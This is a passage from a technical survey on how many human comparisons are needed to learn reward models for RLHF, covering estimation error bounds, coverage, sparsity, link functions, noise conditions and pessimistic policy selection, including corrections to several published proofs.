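The last step holds because the sum equals n times the trace of Σ_Δ⁻¹Σ_Δ, which is nd.

Now combine the two. Moving from w to ŵ changes the loss by at least g·e + (γ/2)‖e‖²_Σ, and since ŵ minimizes the loss, the change can't be positive. Hence

(γ/2)‖e‖²_Σ ≤ −g·e ≤ √(gᵀΣ_Δ⁻¹g)·‖e‖_Σ,

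where the second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Dividing by ‖e‖_Σ, squaring and averaging gives a mean squared margin error of at most d/(γ²n). Zhu and colleagues control the gradient with high probability rather than on average, and obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|e\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a universal constant C. Extra confidence is cheap when d is large. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million adds 11 to a numerator that may already be 4,096.

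The proof gives a somewhat loose bound because it replaces the curvature with the smallest possible slope and the variance of the surprises with its largest possible value, although both equal F′ at the true margin. In large samples the covariance of ŵ is close to H⁻¹/n, which improves the bound from d/(γ²n) to d/(γn). Slopes never exceed 1/4, so the large-sample squared error is also at least 4d/n. With 4,096 features, a typical margin error of 0.5 therefore requires at least 65,536 comparisons. The rm-static dataset, on which Yao and colleagues train reward models, has 76,300.

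When the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound has an extra term that depends on the reward's second derivatives and doesn't shrink as n grows. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the error vanishes for a network whose features change during training.

### Directions that the pairs miss

A small ‖e‖_Σ means accurate margins on the compared pairs, but not necessarily accurate weights. Bounding the error in the weights also requires the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of Σ_Δ. Since eᵀΣ_Δe ≥ λ_min‖e‖², the squared distance between ŵ and w is at most ‖e‖²_Σ/λ_min, as Ge and colleagues spell out. The number of comparisons needed for a given distance then grows like d/λ_min.

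If no pair varies in some direction v, then λ_min is zero. The labels carry no information about the weights along v, so only the cap B on the length of w limits the error there. Zhu and colleagues state their lemma for Σ_Δ + λI, which is always invertible but adds λB² under the square root. This doesn't improve the bound along v, because the squared error there is multiplied by λ, and dividing by λ leaves a bound no smaller than B², which the cap already guaranteed up to a constant.

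Using λ_min for every direction can greatly overstate the error. In large samples with margins near zero, the error along each eigenvector of Σ_Δ has variance 4/(nλⱼ), where λⱼ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. One very small eigenvalue therefore makes the estimate of one combination of weights imprecise, but the estimates of other combinations may still be accurate. If 4,095 eigenvalues equal 1 and one equals 0.0001, the squared distance averages about 56,000/n, whereas using the smallest eigenvalue for every direction gives 164 million/n.

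λ_min also depends on units. Dividing a feature by ten divides its eigenvalue by 100, but the feature's weight becomes ten times larger, so the relative error stays the same. It makes sense to standardize the features before reading anything into a small eigenvalue.

### What the models of Δ imply

A model of the feature differences lets one calculate the eigenvalues before collecting labels. The table compares pairs of situations from the Gaussian and binary models, with the slopes of the link function held fixed.

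| Change in the pairs | Relevant eigenvalue | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two responses rises from 0 to 0.9 | 2 → 0.2 | 10 times as many |
| A yes/no feature is present in 1% of responses instead of 50% | 0.5 → 0.0198 | 25 times as many |
| The prompt largely decides whether a feature appears, so it differs in 9.5% of pairs instead of 50% | 0.5 → 0.095 | 5 times as many |
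| Correlation between two features rises from 0 to 0.9 | 1 → 0.1 | 10 times as many, for the difference between their weights |

The first row follows from Σ_Δ = 2(1 − ρ)Σ, with Σ taken as the identity. In the binary rows, the eigenvalue is the share of pairs in which the feature differs. Out of 10,000 comparisons, about 198 give direct information about the weight of a feature present in 1% of responses, compared with 5,000 for a feature present in half of responses.

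Tenfold is somewhat too high for the first row because similar responses also have smaller margins. The link function is steeper at small margins, so each label is more informative. Suppose the margins have a standard deviation of 2 when the responses are independent. At ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.63 and the average slope rises from 0.15 to 0.23. By the large-sample formula, estimating a direction unrelated to the margin takes about 6.6 times as many comparisons as with independent responses.

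In the last row, the covariance matrix of the two feature differences has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, where c is their correlation and each difference has variance 1. If headings nearly always come with bullet points, we can estimate the sum of their weights quite precisely, but not how that sum is divided between them. A policy that keeps producing headings and bullet points together needs only the sum. But optimization may find responses that have one without the other, and the rewards for those depend on the separate weights.

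### When most pairs are easy

The constant γ shrinks exponentially with the largest margin, M. The logistic slope is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. Raising M from 2 to 8 therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by nearly 100,000 in the finite-sample bound and by about 313 in the large-sample version. Zhu and colleagues cap each feature vector's length at L, so two vectors can be 2L apart and M is 2LB. Their lemma gives γ with LB in the exponent, but the correct value is 2LB, which their proof uses.

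For Gaussian differences, the exponential comes from the proof. A few very easy pairs don't make the others less informative. If margins have a standard deviation of R = 8, about 10% of pairs still have margins within 1 of zero, and the average slope is 0.049, compared with 0.0003 at a margin of 8. The average slope is close to 0.4/R, so the information about directions at right angles to w falls only as 1/R.

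Learning the length of w is harder because the informative pairs have small margins, and their differences are nearly perpendicular to w. The information about length therefore falls like 1.3/R³ as the length R grows.

Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, show that these two effects determine the best possible rate. When Δ has a standard Gaussian distribution, R = ‖w‖ is at least 1 and n is at least a constant times Rd, the best achievable distance between the estimate and w is of order

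√(Rd/n) + √(R³/n).

The first term is the error in direction and the second is the error in length. Dividing the first by R gives the relative error in direction, √(d/(nR)), which falls as the reward gets stronger. So a strong reward makes it easier to rank responses but harder to tell how confident to be in the ranking.

For maximum likelihood, they prove the same rate up to logarithms, plus a term of order R²d/n. They suspect that this term reflects a real bias, because maximum likelihood tends to make the weight vector too long. Their first-order formula gives an excess length of about 0.27 when R = 8 and there are a hundred comparisons per feature, which would make fitted margins about 3% too large. The formula matched their simulations, but it comes from a limit in which d and n grow together and has not been proved for finite samples.

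They also remove the bias with an estimator that finds a direction from one part of the data, fits only the length on another part, and then corrects that length. Without the correction, the fitted length would be too short, because labels look noisier along a slightly wrong direction.

Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, observe that some exponential dependence is unavoidable if one assumes only that the feature differences have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, rather than that they are Gaussian. For example, suppose a single feature differs by exactly 1 in every pair and has a weight of 8. Annotators then prefer the worse response about once in 3,000 comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, there is a 72% chance that they have never done so, in which case maximum likelihood with no cap on the weight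 gives an infinite estimate.

Binary features can behave in either way, depending on w. Suppose 64 independent features each differ by +1 or −1 in every pair. If one feature has a weight of 8 and the rest have none, every margin is ±8 and every slope is 0.0003. If all 64 have a weight of 1, w has the same length, but many margins are near zero and the average slope is 0.049. This fits Chardon and colleagues' finding that, with binary features, maximum likelihood is highly sensitive to the direction of w. A real reward model that depends heavily on one property, such as whether the answer is correct, would be closer to the bad case, where one feature has all the weight. We could still learn about the other weights from pairs whose outputs match on that property.

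How much this matters depends partly on the goal. A classical result is that, with fixed weights and growing n, the expected log loss of the fitted model exceeds that of the true model by about d/(2n), whatever the length of w. Predicting an outcome that is already 99.97% certain doesn't require knowing whether the margin is 8 or 9. But the classical result doesn't specify how large n must be before it applies.

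Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid the exponential scaling by changing which responses are compared (*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*). If three responses have rewards 8, 4 and 0, the first two beat the third 99.97% and 98.2% of the time, so labels from those comparisons barely separate them. The first beats the second 98.2% of the time, while another response with reward 4 would beat the second only 50% of the time, so comparisons against the second response separate rewards of 8 and 4 more clearly.

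The algorithm therefore compares responses from the current policy with those from a second policy, which it periodically replaces with a better one. A lemma bounds how far a response's reward falls short of the best response's. If the response's reward exceeds its comparator's by at most 1, the shortfall is at most 20 times the reward range times the difference between the response's and the best response's win rates against that comparator. The resulting number of comparisons grows polynomially with the reward range. But this guarantee covers the final policy and requires fresh labels throughout training, so it doesn't help recover weights from an existing dataset.

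### The best possible rate, and sparse weights

Without further assumptions, no estimator can improve on d/n by more than a constant factor. This limit comes from the difficulty of distinguishing two nearby weight vectors, w and w + v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their label distributions is at most (v·Δᵢ)²/8 for pair i, because the link's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the total over the dataset is at most n‖v‖²_Σ/8. If ‖v‖²_Σ = 1/n, this bound is 1/8, and even the best test picks the wrong vector at least 37.5% of the time. An error of order 1/n is therefore unavoidable in one direction, and the errors in d separate directions add up to order d/n. Chen and Mazumdar use the same two-candidate argument for the length of w, and their limit holds even when the direction of w is known.

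If only k of the d weights are nonzero, Yao and colleagues show that the best possible squared margin error is of order k·log(d/k)/n. The logarithm appears because we don't know which k features matter, and k·log(d/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible sets of k features. With d = 2,048 and k = 10, the numerator drops from 2,048 to about 53.

They prove that searching over every set of k features achieves this rate, but here that would require more than 10²⁶ separate fits. A practical alternative adds β times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which makes many weights exactly zero. With β proportional to 1/√n, its squared error is guaranteed to be at most of order √(k·log d/n), with no condition on the eigenvalues of Σ_Δ.

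The rate with the worse exponent can be more useful at realistic sample sizes. Suppose again that d = 2,048 and k = 10, with every margin capped at 1 and a confidence level of 95%. The squared difference between two margins from −1 to 1 is at most 4, so a bound is informative only below 4. With the constants in the theorems, the bound for exhaustive search falls below 4 at about 18,000 comparisons, and the bound for the penalized fit does so at about 3,000.

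The penalized fit also has a faster guarantee, of order k·log d/n, if ‖e‖²_Σ is at least half the squared length of e for every error vector e concentrated on at most k features. Because of this restricted eigenvalue condition, the guarantee also bounds the ordinary distance to w, even when λ_min is zero because there are more features than comparisons.

However, this condition is hard to reconcile with the other assumptions. Applied to one feature at a time, it requires each feature's mean squared difference to be at least 1/2. The mean squared length of Δ is then at least d/2, so with 2,048 features some pair must be at least 32 apart. Yao and colleagues treat the maximum distance L as a fixed constant, but if L is 32 and the weights have length 1, the worst-case margin is 32 and the worst-case slope is about 10⁻¹⁴. Bounding margins differently would probably fix this. If no single feature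 difference exceeds 1, weights with k nonzero entries and length at most B can't give a margin above B√k, however large d is.

In their experiments with frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B, the penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3% on two preference datasets. With full fine-tuning, it raised accuracy by 0.9% on one of them. On frozen features with the rm-static data, the fitted weights used about 4.5% of the 2,048 features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200.

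It's less clear that the true weights are sparse. The baseline had no penalty, and almost any penalty should help when there are fewer comparisons than features. The share of features in use also grew with the amount of data. Like Bower and Balzano's salience rule, sparsity depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary for a hidden layer.

### Other link functions

The derivation used two properties of the logistic link: its loss curves upwards throughout the range of margins, and no label can have an unlimited effect on the gradient. Ge and colleagues extend the bound to any link for which some γ > 0 satisfies

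F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) ≥ γ for all z.

The left side, divided by F(z)², is the second derivative of −log F.

No link can meet this condition as stated. Because F never exceeds 1, the condition would make the second derivative of −log F at least γ everywhere, so −log F would have to rise without limit in both directions. But −log F tends to zero for large margins, because F tends to 1.

The proof needs the condition only for margins that can occur, which in this setting lie between −1 and 1. On that range, the logistic link satisfies the condition with γ = 0.014 and the Gaussian link with γ = 0.020, so the result holds for both, but these small values of γ make the bound loose. For the logistic link, keeping the division by F² would raise γ to 0.197 and cut the number of comparisons in the bound by a factor of about 190.

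Their proof also assumes F′ is smaller than F, which isn't always true. For the Gaussian link at −1, F′ is 0.242 and F is 0.159. On a bounded range, this changes only the constant. Yao and colleagues track the ratio explicitly and state the curvature condition only for margins that can occur, which is safer.

Some plausible links fail even then. If annotators reverse 1% of labels at random, the loss stops being convex when a label contradicts a margin larger than about 2.3, so a dataset with larger margins would need a different proof. The mixture links that Kallus used, which are nearly flat around zero, have the same problem at small margins.

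### Why noise can help

Ge and colleagues show that perfectly consistent annotators can make the weights impossible to learn. Suppose that in every pair one response is better on every feature. Since their setting allows only non-negative weights, a noise-free annotator always prefers that response, whatever the weights are. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then produce identical labels. These vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 (about 0.71) away from one of them, no matter how many such pairs are compared.

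With logistic noise, the same pairs become informative because how often annotators choose the lower-reward response depends on the size of the reward margin, while a noise-free label depends only on its sign. For a pair with Δ = (0.5, 0.1), annotators prefer the better response 62% of the time if the weights are (1, 0) and 52% of the time if they are (0, 1). About 280 labels are enough to tell these weights apart with a 5% chance of error whichever is correct.

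This depends on knowing the link, which is needed to convert a preference rate of 62% into a margin of 0.5. If the noise is milder than assumed, the fitted margins will be too large. If the link is known only to be increasing, the comparisons still provide some information about the weights. For example, if annotators prefer the better response more often when Δ = (0.5, 0.1) than when Δ = (0.1, 0.5), the first weight must be larger than the second under any increasing link.

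The impossibility result concerns one unfavorable distribution of pairs. Each noise-free label rules out the weights on one side of a plane perpendicular to Δ. If these planes cut through the set of candidate weights in enough places, the direction of w can still be learned accurately. When one response is better on everything, the plane misses the set, so the label rules out no candidates. Pairs of strong-model and weak-model responses may be close to this case. If the strong model's answers are more accurate, clearer and more complete, a very consistent judge's labels will provide little evidence about how the judge weighs one quality against another.

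### From weights to policies

Let u_π be the average feature vector of the responses that a policy π produces, so that its average reward is w·u_π. One can subtract a fixed reference vector v from every u_π without changing which policy is best. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated value of π is then at most ‖e‖_Σ·c(π), where

$$c(\pi) \;=\; \sqrt{(u_\pi - v)^\top\,\Sigma_\Delta^{-1}\,(u_\pi - v)}.$$

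The coefficient c(π) measures how poorly the comparisons cover the policy. It is small if the pairs vary a lot in the directions where the policy differs from v, and infinite if the policy differs from v in a direction that no pair covers.

The choice of v can matter. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the first feature, so the first response has an infinite coefficient when v = 0. With v = (1, 0) the coefficient is 1, which makes more sense because the shared feature can't affect which response is preferred. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

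Choosing the policy with the highest fitted reward gives a shortfall of at most ‖e‖_Σ times the sum of two coefficients, one for the best policy and one for the chosen policy. The chosen policy's coefficient is the problem, because maximizing the fitted reward tends to select policies with overestimated values, and the overestimates are largest where coverage is poor.

A pessimistic method subtracts the possible error before choosing. It ranks policies by

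ŵ·(u_π − v) − f·c(π),

where f is an upper limit on ‖e‖_Σ that holds with high probability. When it holds, this score never exceeds the policy's true value relative to v. The chosen policy is thus at least as good as its own score, which is at least the best policy's score, which is within 2f·c of the best policy's true value. The shortfall is at most 2f·c(π*), where π* is the best policy, and the coverage of every other policy drops out.

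The example that separates the two methods has one prompt, four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with B |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

B beats C in their only comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, so A and B look better than C and D, and choosing A or B loses at least 1 in true reward. Further comparisons of A with B don't correct the first weight because both have the first feature. But ‖e‖_Σ shrinks towards zero as n grows, since the comparison of B with C makes up only 1/n of the data.

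D is well covered even though no comparison includes it, because D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, and A and B were compared many times. With C as the reference, D's coefficient is close to 1, while those of A and B are at least √n. The limit f shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty on D vanishes but the penalties on A and B do not. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the shortfall of the pessimistic method shrank towards zero, as the theory predicts, while the shortfall of plain maximum likelihood did not.

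The failure depends on one pair being compared only once. If 1% of the data compared B with C, the first weight would eventually converge and plain maximum likelihood would also choose D. In general, the plain method works when the data cover every policy that might rank first. Pessimism needs coverage only of the best policy, or of any policy good enough to be worth matching. It also has an optimality guarantee. Among problems where the best policy's coefficient is at most Λ, every method has a worst-case shortfall of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) when n is large enough. Ten times worse coverage can therefore require a hundred times as many comparisons for the same shortfall.

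The theoretical value of f is too large to use in practice. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and margins up to 8, √(d/n)/γ is about 600, so the penalty would outweigh any difference in fitted reward. A developer would have to tune the multiplier instead, and would lose the guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks, and suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. This seems right when the compared responses came from that model. If they came from other models, a response typical of the starting model can still differ from the reference in a direction that the comparisons never covered.

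## How many comparisons predict preferences correctly

A fitted reward can rank well even when its weights are far from the true ones, because ranking depends only on the sign of the margin. For example, if one response in every pair is better on every feature, perfectly consistent labels provide no information about the non-negative true weights. Any non-negative weights will still predict every future label from that source correctly.

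Ge and colleagues define prediction error as the share of new pairs that the fitted reward orders differently from the true reward. The new pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.

### Labels without noise

If annotators always choose the response with the higher reward, predicting their labels means learning a halfspace, bounded by the plane through the origin perpendicular to w. By a classical result that Ge and colleagues apply, about

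(d + log(1/δ))/ε

comparisons are enough to bring the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, up to a constant factor and whatever the distribution of the pairs.

A counting argument explains this. A weight vector that misorders more than a fraction ε of pairs matches n independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are infinitely many weight vectors, but planes through the origin can split n points in only about (n/d)^d ways, ignoring constants. Once εn is somewhat larger than the logarithm of that number, every vector that misorders more than a fraction ε of pairs probably disagrees with at least one label. For a learner that returns any weights consistent with the labels, this adds a factor of log(1/ε) to the d term.

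With 4,096 features and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 82,000 comparisons. Halving ε only doubles that number. The formula does not include the eigenvalues of Σ_Δ. If the training pairs never differ in some direction, new pairs from the same source almost never do either, so a wrong weight in that direction causes almost no errors.

### An adversary who supplies near-ties

This guarantee fails when labels are noisy. Ge and colleagues prove that no efficient learner exists for any link continuous at zero, including the logistic and Gaussian links. An adversary only has to choose a distribution that always produces the same pair, with a margin very close to zero.

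For example, suppose there is only one pair of responses, with Δ = (h, −h) for a small positive h. The weights (1, 0) give a margin of h and the weights (0, 1) give −h. Under the logistic link, annotators prefer the first response with probability close to 1/2 + h/4 with the first weights and 1/2 − h/4 with the second. Choosing between the two with a 5% chance of error takes about 10.8/h² labels, which is 108,000 for h = 0.01 and 10.8 million for h = 0.001. The wrong choice misorders the only pair, so it predicts every preference incorrectly.

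The theorem's number of comparisons is exponential in 1/ε only because the proof sets the chance that the less preferred output wins to within e^(−1/ε) of 1/2. The same argument shows that no finite number of comparisons works for every distribution. A distribution-free guarantee requires fixing n before the adversary picks the pair, and for any n there is a pair so close to a tie that n labels hardly help.

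Nobody collects data this way on purpose, but comparing similar responses comes close to it. If margins have a standard deviation of 2 when the two responses are independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 when the responses' rewards have a correlation of 0.99. In that case, 38% of pairs have margins within 0.1 of zero.

### What a wrong order costs

One could reply that mistakes on near-ties hardly matter, because each one lowers the reward by only h, even though the adversary can make the learner misorder every pair.

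If one picks between two responses by the majority of n labels, the expected loss is the margin h times the chance of picking the worse response, or roughly h·Φ(−h√n/2). This loss peaks at 0.34/√n, when h = 1.5/√n, because mistakes at smaller margins are more frequent but lose less, and mistakes become very rare as the margin grows. With 10,000 labels, the expected loss is therefore at most 0.0034, even if an adversary chooses the margin. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) proves a similar bound for choosing the best response to each prompt under a linear reward. The expected shortfall is at most a constant divided by √n. The bound requires no condition on near-ties, but the constant depends on how well the comparisons cover the responses.

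If Δ is Gaussian with identity covariance, the fitted reward misorders a share θ/π of pairs, where θ is the angle between the fitted and true weights. These pairs tend to have small margins, so misordering them loses little reward. For example, with 4,096 features, margins with a standard deviation of 2, and 100,000 comparisons, the large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives a θ of about 0.26, so the fitted reward misorders 8% of pairs. Their average margin is 0.32, compared with 1.6 for all pairs, so the average loss over all pairs is only 0.026. Four times as much data halves the share of misordered pairs and cuts the loss to a quarter.

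Accuracy against labels also treats near-ties leniently, because at a margin of 0.01 even the correct choice agrees with only 50.25% of annotators. Wills and colleagues use this to bound the loss of label accuracy without any condition on near-ties. Suppose a share η of annotators prefer y₁ and the model predicts q. If the model picks the less popular response, it loses |2η − 1| in accuracy. Since 1/2 then lies between η and q, the loss is at most 2|η − q|. Pinsker's inequality bounds |η − q| by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities, and the average of that divergence is the excess logistic loss. Therefore

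loss of label accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss).

When the excess loss is the classical d/(2n), the right side is √(d/n), which is 20 percentage points for 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons. The true loss in the Gaussian example is about 1.3 points, so the bound is valid but very loose.

The inequality also applies to preferences that no reward fits. Wills and colleagues show that if each response can be given any reward, the lowest achievable excess loss is at most 1/24 of the mean squared sum of log-odds around a triangle of responses. For the three responses with 70% preferences for A over B, B over C and A over C, this bound is 0.0066 when responses are drawn uniformly, which allows an accuracy loss of 11.5 points. The actual accuracy loss is zero, because the best-fitting reward still orders all three pairs correctly. But for the three suppliers whose pooled data form a cycle,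 any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, however many comparisons are collected.

The reply's weakness is that margins are measured in units of label noise. Annotators may barely notice a subtle factual error, so the margin between the right and wrong answers can be small even though the mistake matters a lot to whoever relies on it. A developer worried about such errors would want the answers ranked correctly, as well as a small average loss.

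### Bounding the share of near-ties

To guarantee the right order on most pairs, one has to assume that near-ties are rare. For a Gaussian margin with mean zero and standard deviation s, the density never exceeds 0.4/s, so

P(|w·Δ| ≤ h) ≤ 0.8h/s.

With a standard deviation of s = 2, at most 2% of pairs have margins within 0.05 of zero. If s varies across prompts, the average of 1/s over prompts replaces 1/s, so a few prompts with nearly identical responses can account for most of the near-ties.

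Learning theorists state the assumption in terms of label errors. Let η(Δ) = F(−|w·Δ|) be the chance of an upset. The Tsybakov noise condition, with constants A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1, requires

$$P\big(\eta(\Delta)\ge \tfrac12-t\big)\;\le\; A\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}\qquad\text{for } 0<t\le \tfrac12.$$

A larger α means fewer labels that are close to coin flips. The condition imposes no restriction at α = 0 and rules out almost all such labels as α approaches 1.

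The condition follows directly from a bounded density of the margin. Suppose the density is at most K, so that the share of pairs within h of a tie is at most 2Kh. Under the logistic link, the chance of an upset is at least 1/2 − t exactly when

|w·Δ| ≤ log((1 + 2t)/(1 − 2t)),

and for t up to 1/4 the right side is at most 4.4t. The share of such pairs is therefore at most 8.8Kt. For larger t, the condition holds trivially if A is at least 4. So it holds with α = 1/2 and A equal to the larger of 8.8K and 4. For a Gaussian margin, 8.8K is about 3.5/s.

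Other links work too, as long as F(h) − 1/2 is at least c·h near zero for some positive c. A smaller c gives a larger A, so a link that is nearly flat around zero makes many more labels uninformative. The margin's distribution needn't be Gaussian either. If it is log-concave, its density is at most 1/s, which gives 2h/s instead of 0.8h/s.

#### Exact ties

Binary features can break the condition because they can give a margin of exactly zero a positive probability. For example, if twenty independent features each appear in 5% of responses and have equal weights, 31% of pairs are exact ties. The left side of the condition then never falls below 0.31, while the right side goes to zero as t does.

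Ge and colleagues settle exact ties by a coin flip, so any prediction is wrong on half of them, and the error in this example cannot fall below 15.5%. Because of this convention, their noise-free theorem strictly requires a distribution without exact ties. Leaving these pairs out makes more sense, since neither answer is wrong. With equal weights of 0.5, every remaining margin is then at least 0.5, so there are no near-ties. Unequal weights produce some, because twenty features allow about 3.5 billion different values of Δ, and some of the margins can be very close to zero without equalling it.

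### From well-behaved features to few near-ties

Ge and colleagues prove a positive theorem of this kind. They assume that the joint vector of both responses' features is isotropic and well-behaved in the sense defined by Diakonikolas and colleagues, derive the Tsybakov condition from this, and then apply Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm for noisy halfspaces. The conclusion is essentially correct, but the proof in the June 2024 version of the paper has gaps.

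The proof bounds how often the sum of the two rewards is close to zero, but near-ties depend on their difference. To connect the two, it uses the fact that the difference between two non-negative rewards is no larger than their sum. This means that a small sum implies a small difference, but the proof requires the reverse, which is false. For example, two good responses with a reward of 0.8 each have a difference of zero and a sum of 1.6.

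The bound on the sum also fails to shrink. It equals 8Uh³ + 2e^(1−h/β), where U and β are the constants for the maximum density and the tails. At h = 0 this is 5.4, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The theorem's condition on the link is an upper bound on F⁻¹ at arguments below 1/2, where F⁻¹ is negative, so every link satisfies it. The proof needs a bound on the size of F⁻¹ near 1/2, which the condition F(h) − 1/2 ≥ c·h provides.

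One can repair the argument by working with Δ directly. Suppose Δ is well-behaved after rescaling. Choose three perpendicular axes, the first along w, and let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the coordinates of Δ on them. Either z₂ and z₃ are both at most r in size, or one of them is larger, so

$$P(|z_1|\le h)\;\le\; 8Uhr^2+2e^{1-r/\beta}.$$

The first term is the maximum density times the volume of a box, and the second comes from the tail condition. The published proof sets r equal to h. Setting r = β·log(1/h) instead gives a bound of 8Uβ²h·log²(1/h) + 5.5h, which goes to zero almost as fast as h. The margin is z₁ times the length of w, so the Tsybakov condition holds for every α below 1/2. Working with Δ also removes a conflict in the assumptions. Isotropy requires the features to have mean zero, but features between 0 and 1 can't have mean zero unless they are all zero.

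The algorithm then needs about

β⁴·(dUA/(RLε))^(O(1/α))·log(1/δ)

comparisons, where L and R describe the region around the origin in which the density is at least L. This is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but the power contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't help to plan a dataset.

The number is large partly because the algorithm assumes little about the labels, allowing the chance of an upset to vary arbitrarily from pair to pair within the Tsybakov condition. With a known logistic link and Gaussian differences, maximum likelihood needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons. The dependence on ε is 1/ε², rather than the 1/ε of the halfspace bound, because the labels are noisy. For 4,096 features, margins with a standard deviation of 2 and a 5% error, the large-sample formula gives about 270,000 comparisons.

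### Faster rates when the best response is clear

A policy that picks one response to each prompt depends on a different kind of near-tie. What matters is the gap between the best response and the runner-up, even if annotators never compared those two. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* assumes that the share of prompts with a gap of at most t is no more than a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). Let V be the squared error of the fitted rewards, summed over the possible responses and averaged over prompts. The shortfall in true reward from always picking the response with the highest fitted reward is then at most of order

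V^(1/(3−2α)),

compared with V^(1/3) without the condition.

These exponents aren't the best possible. The loss on a prompt is at most e, the sum of the errors on the best response and the chosen one, so the average loss is at most of order V^(1/2) even without the condition. With the condition, one can split the prompts at a gap of t. On prompts with larger gaps, the choice can be wrong only if e exceeds t, so the loss is at most e²/t, which averages at most 2V/t. The other prompts are rare, and by Cauchy–Schwarz they contribute at most √(2V) times the square root of their share. Choosing t to balance the two parts gives a bound of order V^(1/(2−α)).

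| α | Share of prompts with gap at most t | Published exponent of V | Exponent from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no restriction | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | of order t | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | of order t² | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| close to 1 | almost no small gaps | close to 1 | close to 1 |

If V falls as 1/n and α = 1/2, halving the shortfall takes 4 times as many comparisons under the published exponent and 2.8 times as many under the other. Clear preferences speed up learning, but the published comparison overstates how slow learning is without them.

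For deep networks, V falls much more slowly than 1/n. The theorem bounds it by roughly n^(−b/(d+2b)), where b measures the smoothness of the true reward and d is the number of inputs. This rate has the same form as Fang and colleagues' and is likewise too slow to be useful with thousands of inputs, even when α is close to 1.

The paper also reports a simulation with ten inputs, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons. For between 10% and 80% of the comparisons, the researchers replaced the true preference probability with a random value from 0.4 to 0.6. As this share increased, the shortfall on clean test data grew and varied more between runs. This shows that ambiguous labels are harmful, but it doesn't test the margin condition, because the gaps between the true rewards stayed the same. On average, replacing a share m of the probabilities turns the link F into (1 − m)F +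 m/2. At m = 0.8, the slope at zero is a fifth of its original value, so ordering two nearly equal responses takes about 25 times as many labels.

#### Exponential rates

If there are finitely many prompts and responses and every gap is fixed, the shortfall eventually shrinks exponentially as comparisons are added. In the simplest case, there are two responses with a margin of 0.5, and annotators prefer the better one 62% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of n labels is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.03n), which is 5% for 100 labels and about 10⁻¹³ for 1,000.

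Chen and Tan extend this to linear rewards with an algorithm called RL-LOW. To rank two responses, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of the differences that annotators compared. It then applies the same weights to the observed log-odds of winning, after clipping win rates that are too extreme for the assumed range of rewards. Many sets of weights may reproduce the same difference, and the algorithm picks the one that minimizes

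γ = Σ u²/N,

where u is the weight on a compared pair and N is that pair's share of the dataset. This sum stands in for the variance of the estimated margin. If annotators compared A with B every time, γ = 1 for that pair. If half the comparisons are A with C and half are C with B, both weights are 1 and γ = 4, so going through C takes four times as much data.

The hardness H is the largest value of γ/gap² over all prompts and all responses other than the best, where the gap is measured from the best response. For large enough n, the expected shortfall is at most e^(−n/(cH)), where the constant c depends only on the range of rewards. The dependence on H can't be improved in general, because every problem in a broad class can be paired with another at most eight times as hard, and no algorithm can beat this exponential rate on both, except by improving the constant.

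The exponential rate and the 1/√n rate are compatible because the first applies when the gaps stay fixed as n grows, and the second when the smallest gap can shrink with n. The second case seems more relevant to language models. If rewards are Gaussian, the best of 16 responses leads the runner-up by 0.48 standard deviations on average. But over 1,000 prompts, the smallest gap would typically be around 0.0005 standard deviations, which makes H at least several million even when γ is only 1. The exponential rate sets in only once n is well beyond that, when the remaining mistakes lose almost no reward.

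### Margin and connectivity

So far, the pairs to predict have mostly come from the same source as the training pairs. In practice a developer may train on one set of comparisons and rank responses from another. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well the first constrains the second with a quantity they call connectivity:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}\;=\;\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\text{mean squared difference between the margins of } f \text{ and } g \text{ on the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over the responses to be ranked, averaged over prompts}}.$$

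Here f and g range over all rewards the model could represent. If two of them agree on every compared pair but order the test responses differently, the numerator is zero and so is λ_conn. We take the variance within each prompt, so a shift b(x) doesn't count as disagreement.

For two test responses drawn independently for the same prompt, the mean squared difference between the margins of f and g is twice that variance. The mean squared margin error on test pairs is therefore at most 2/λ_conn times the error on the compared pairs.

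#### The accuracy bound

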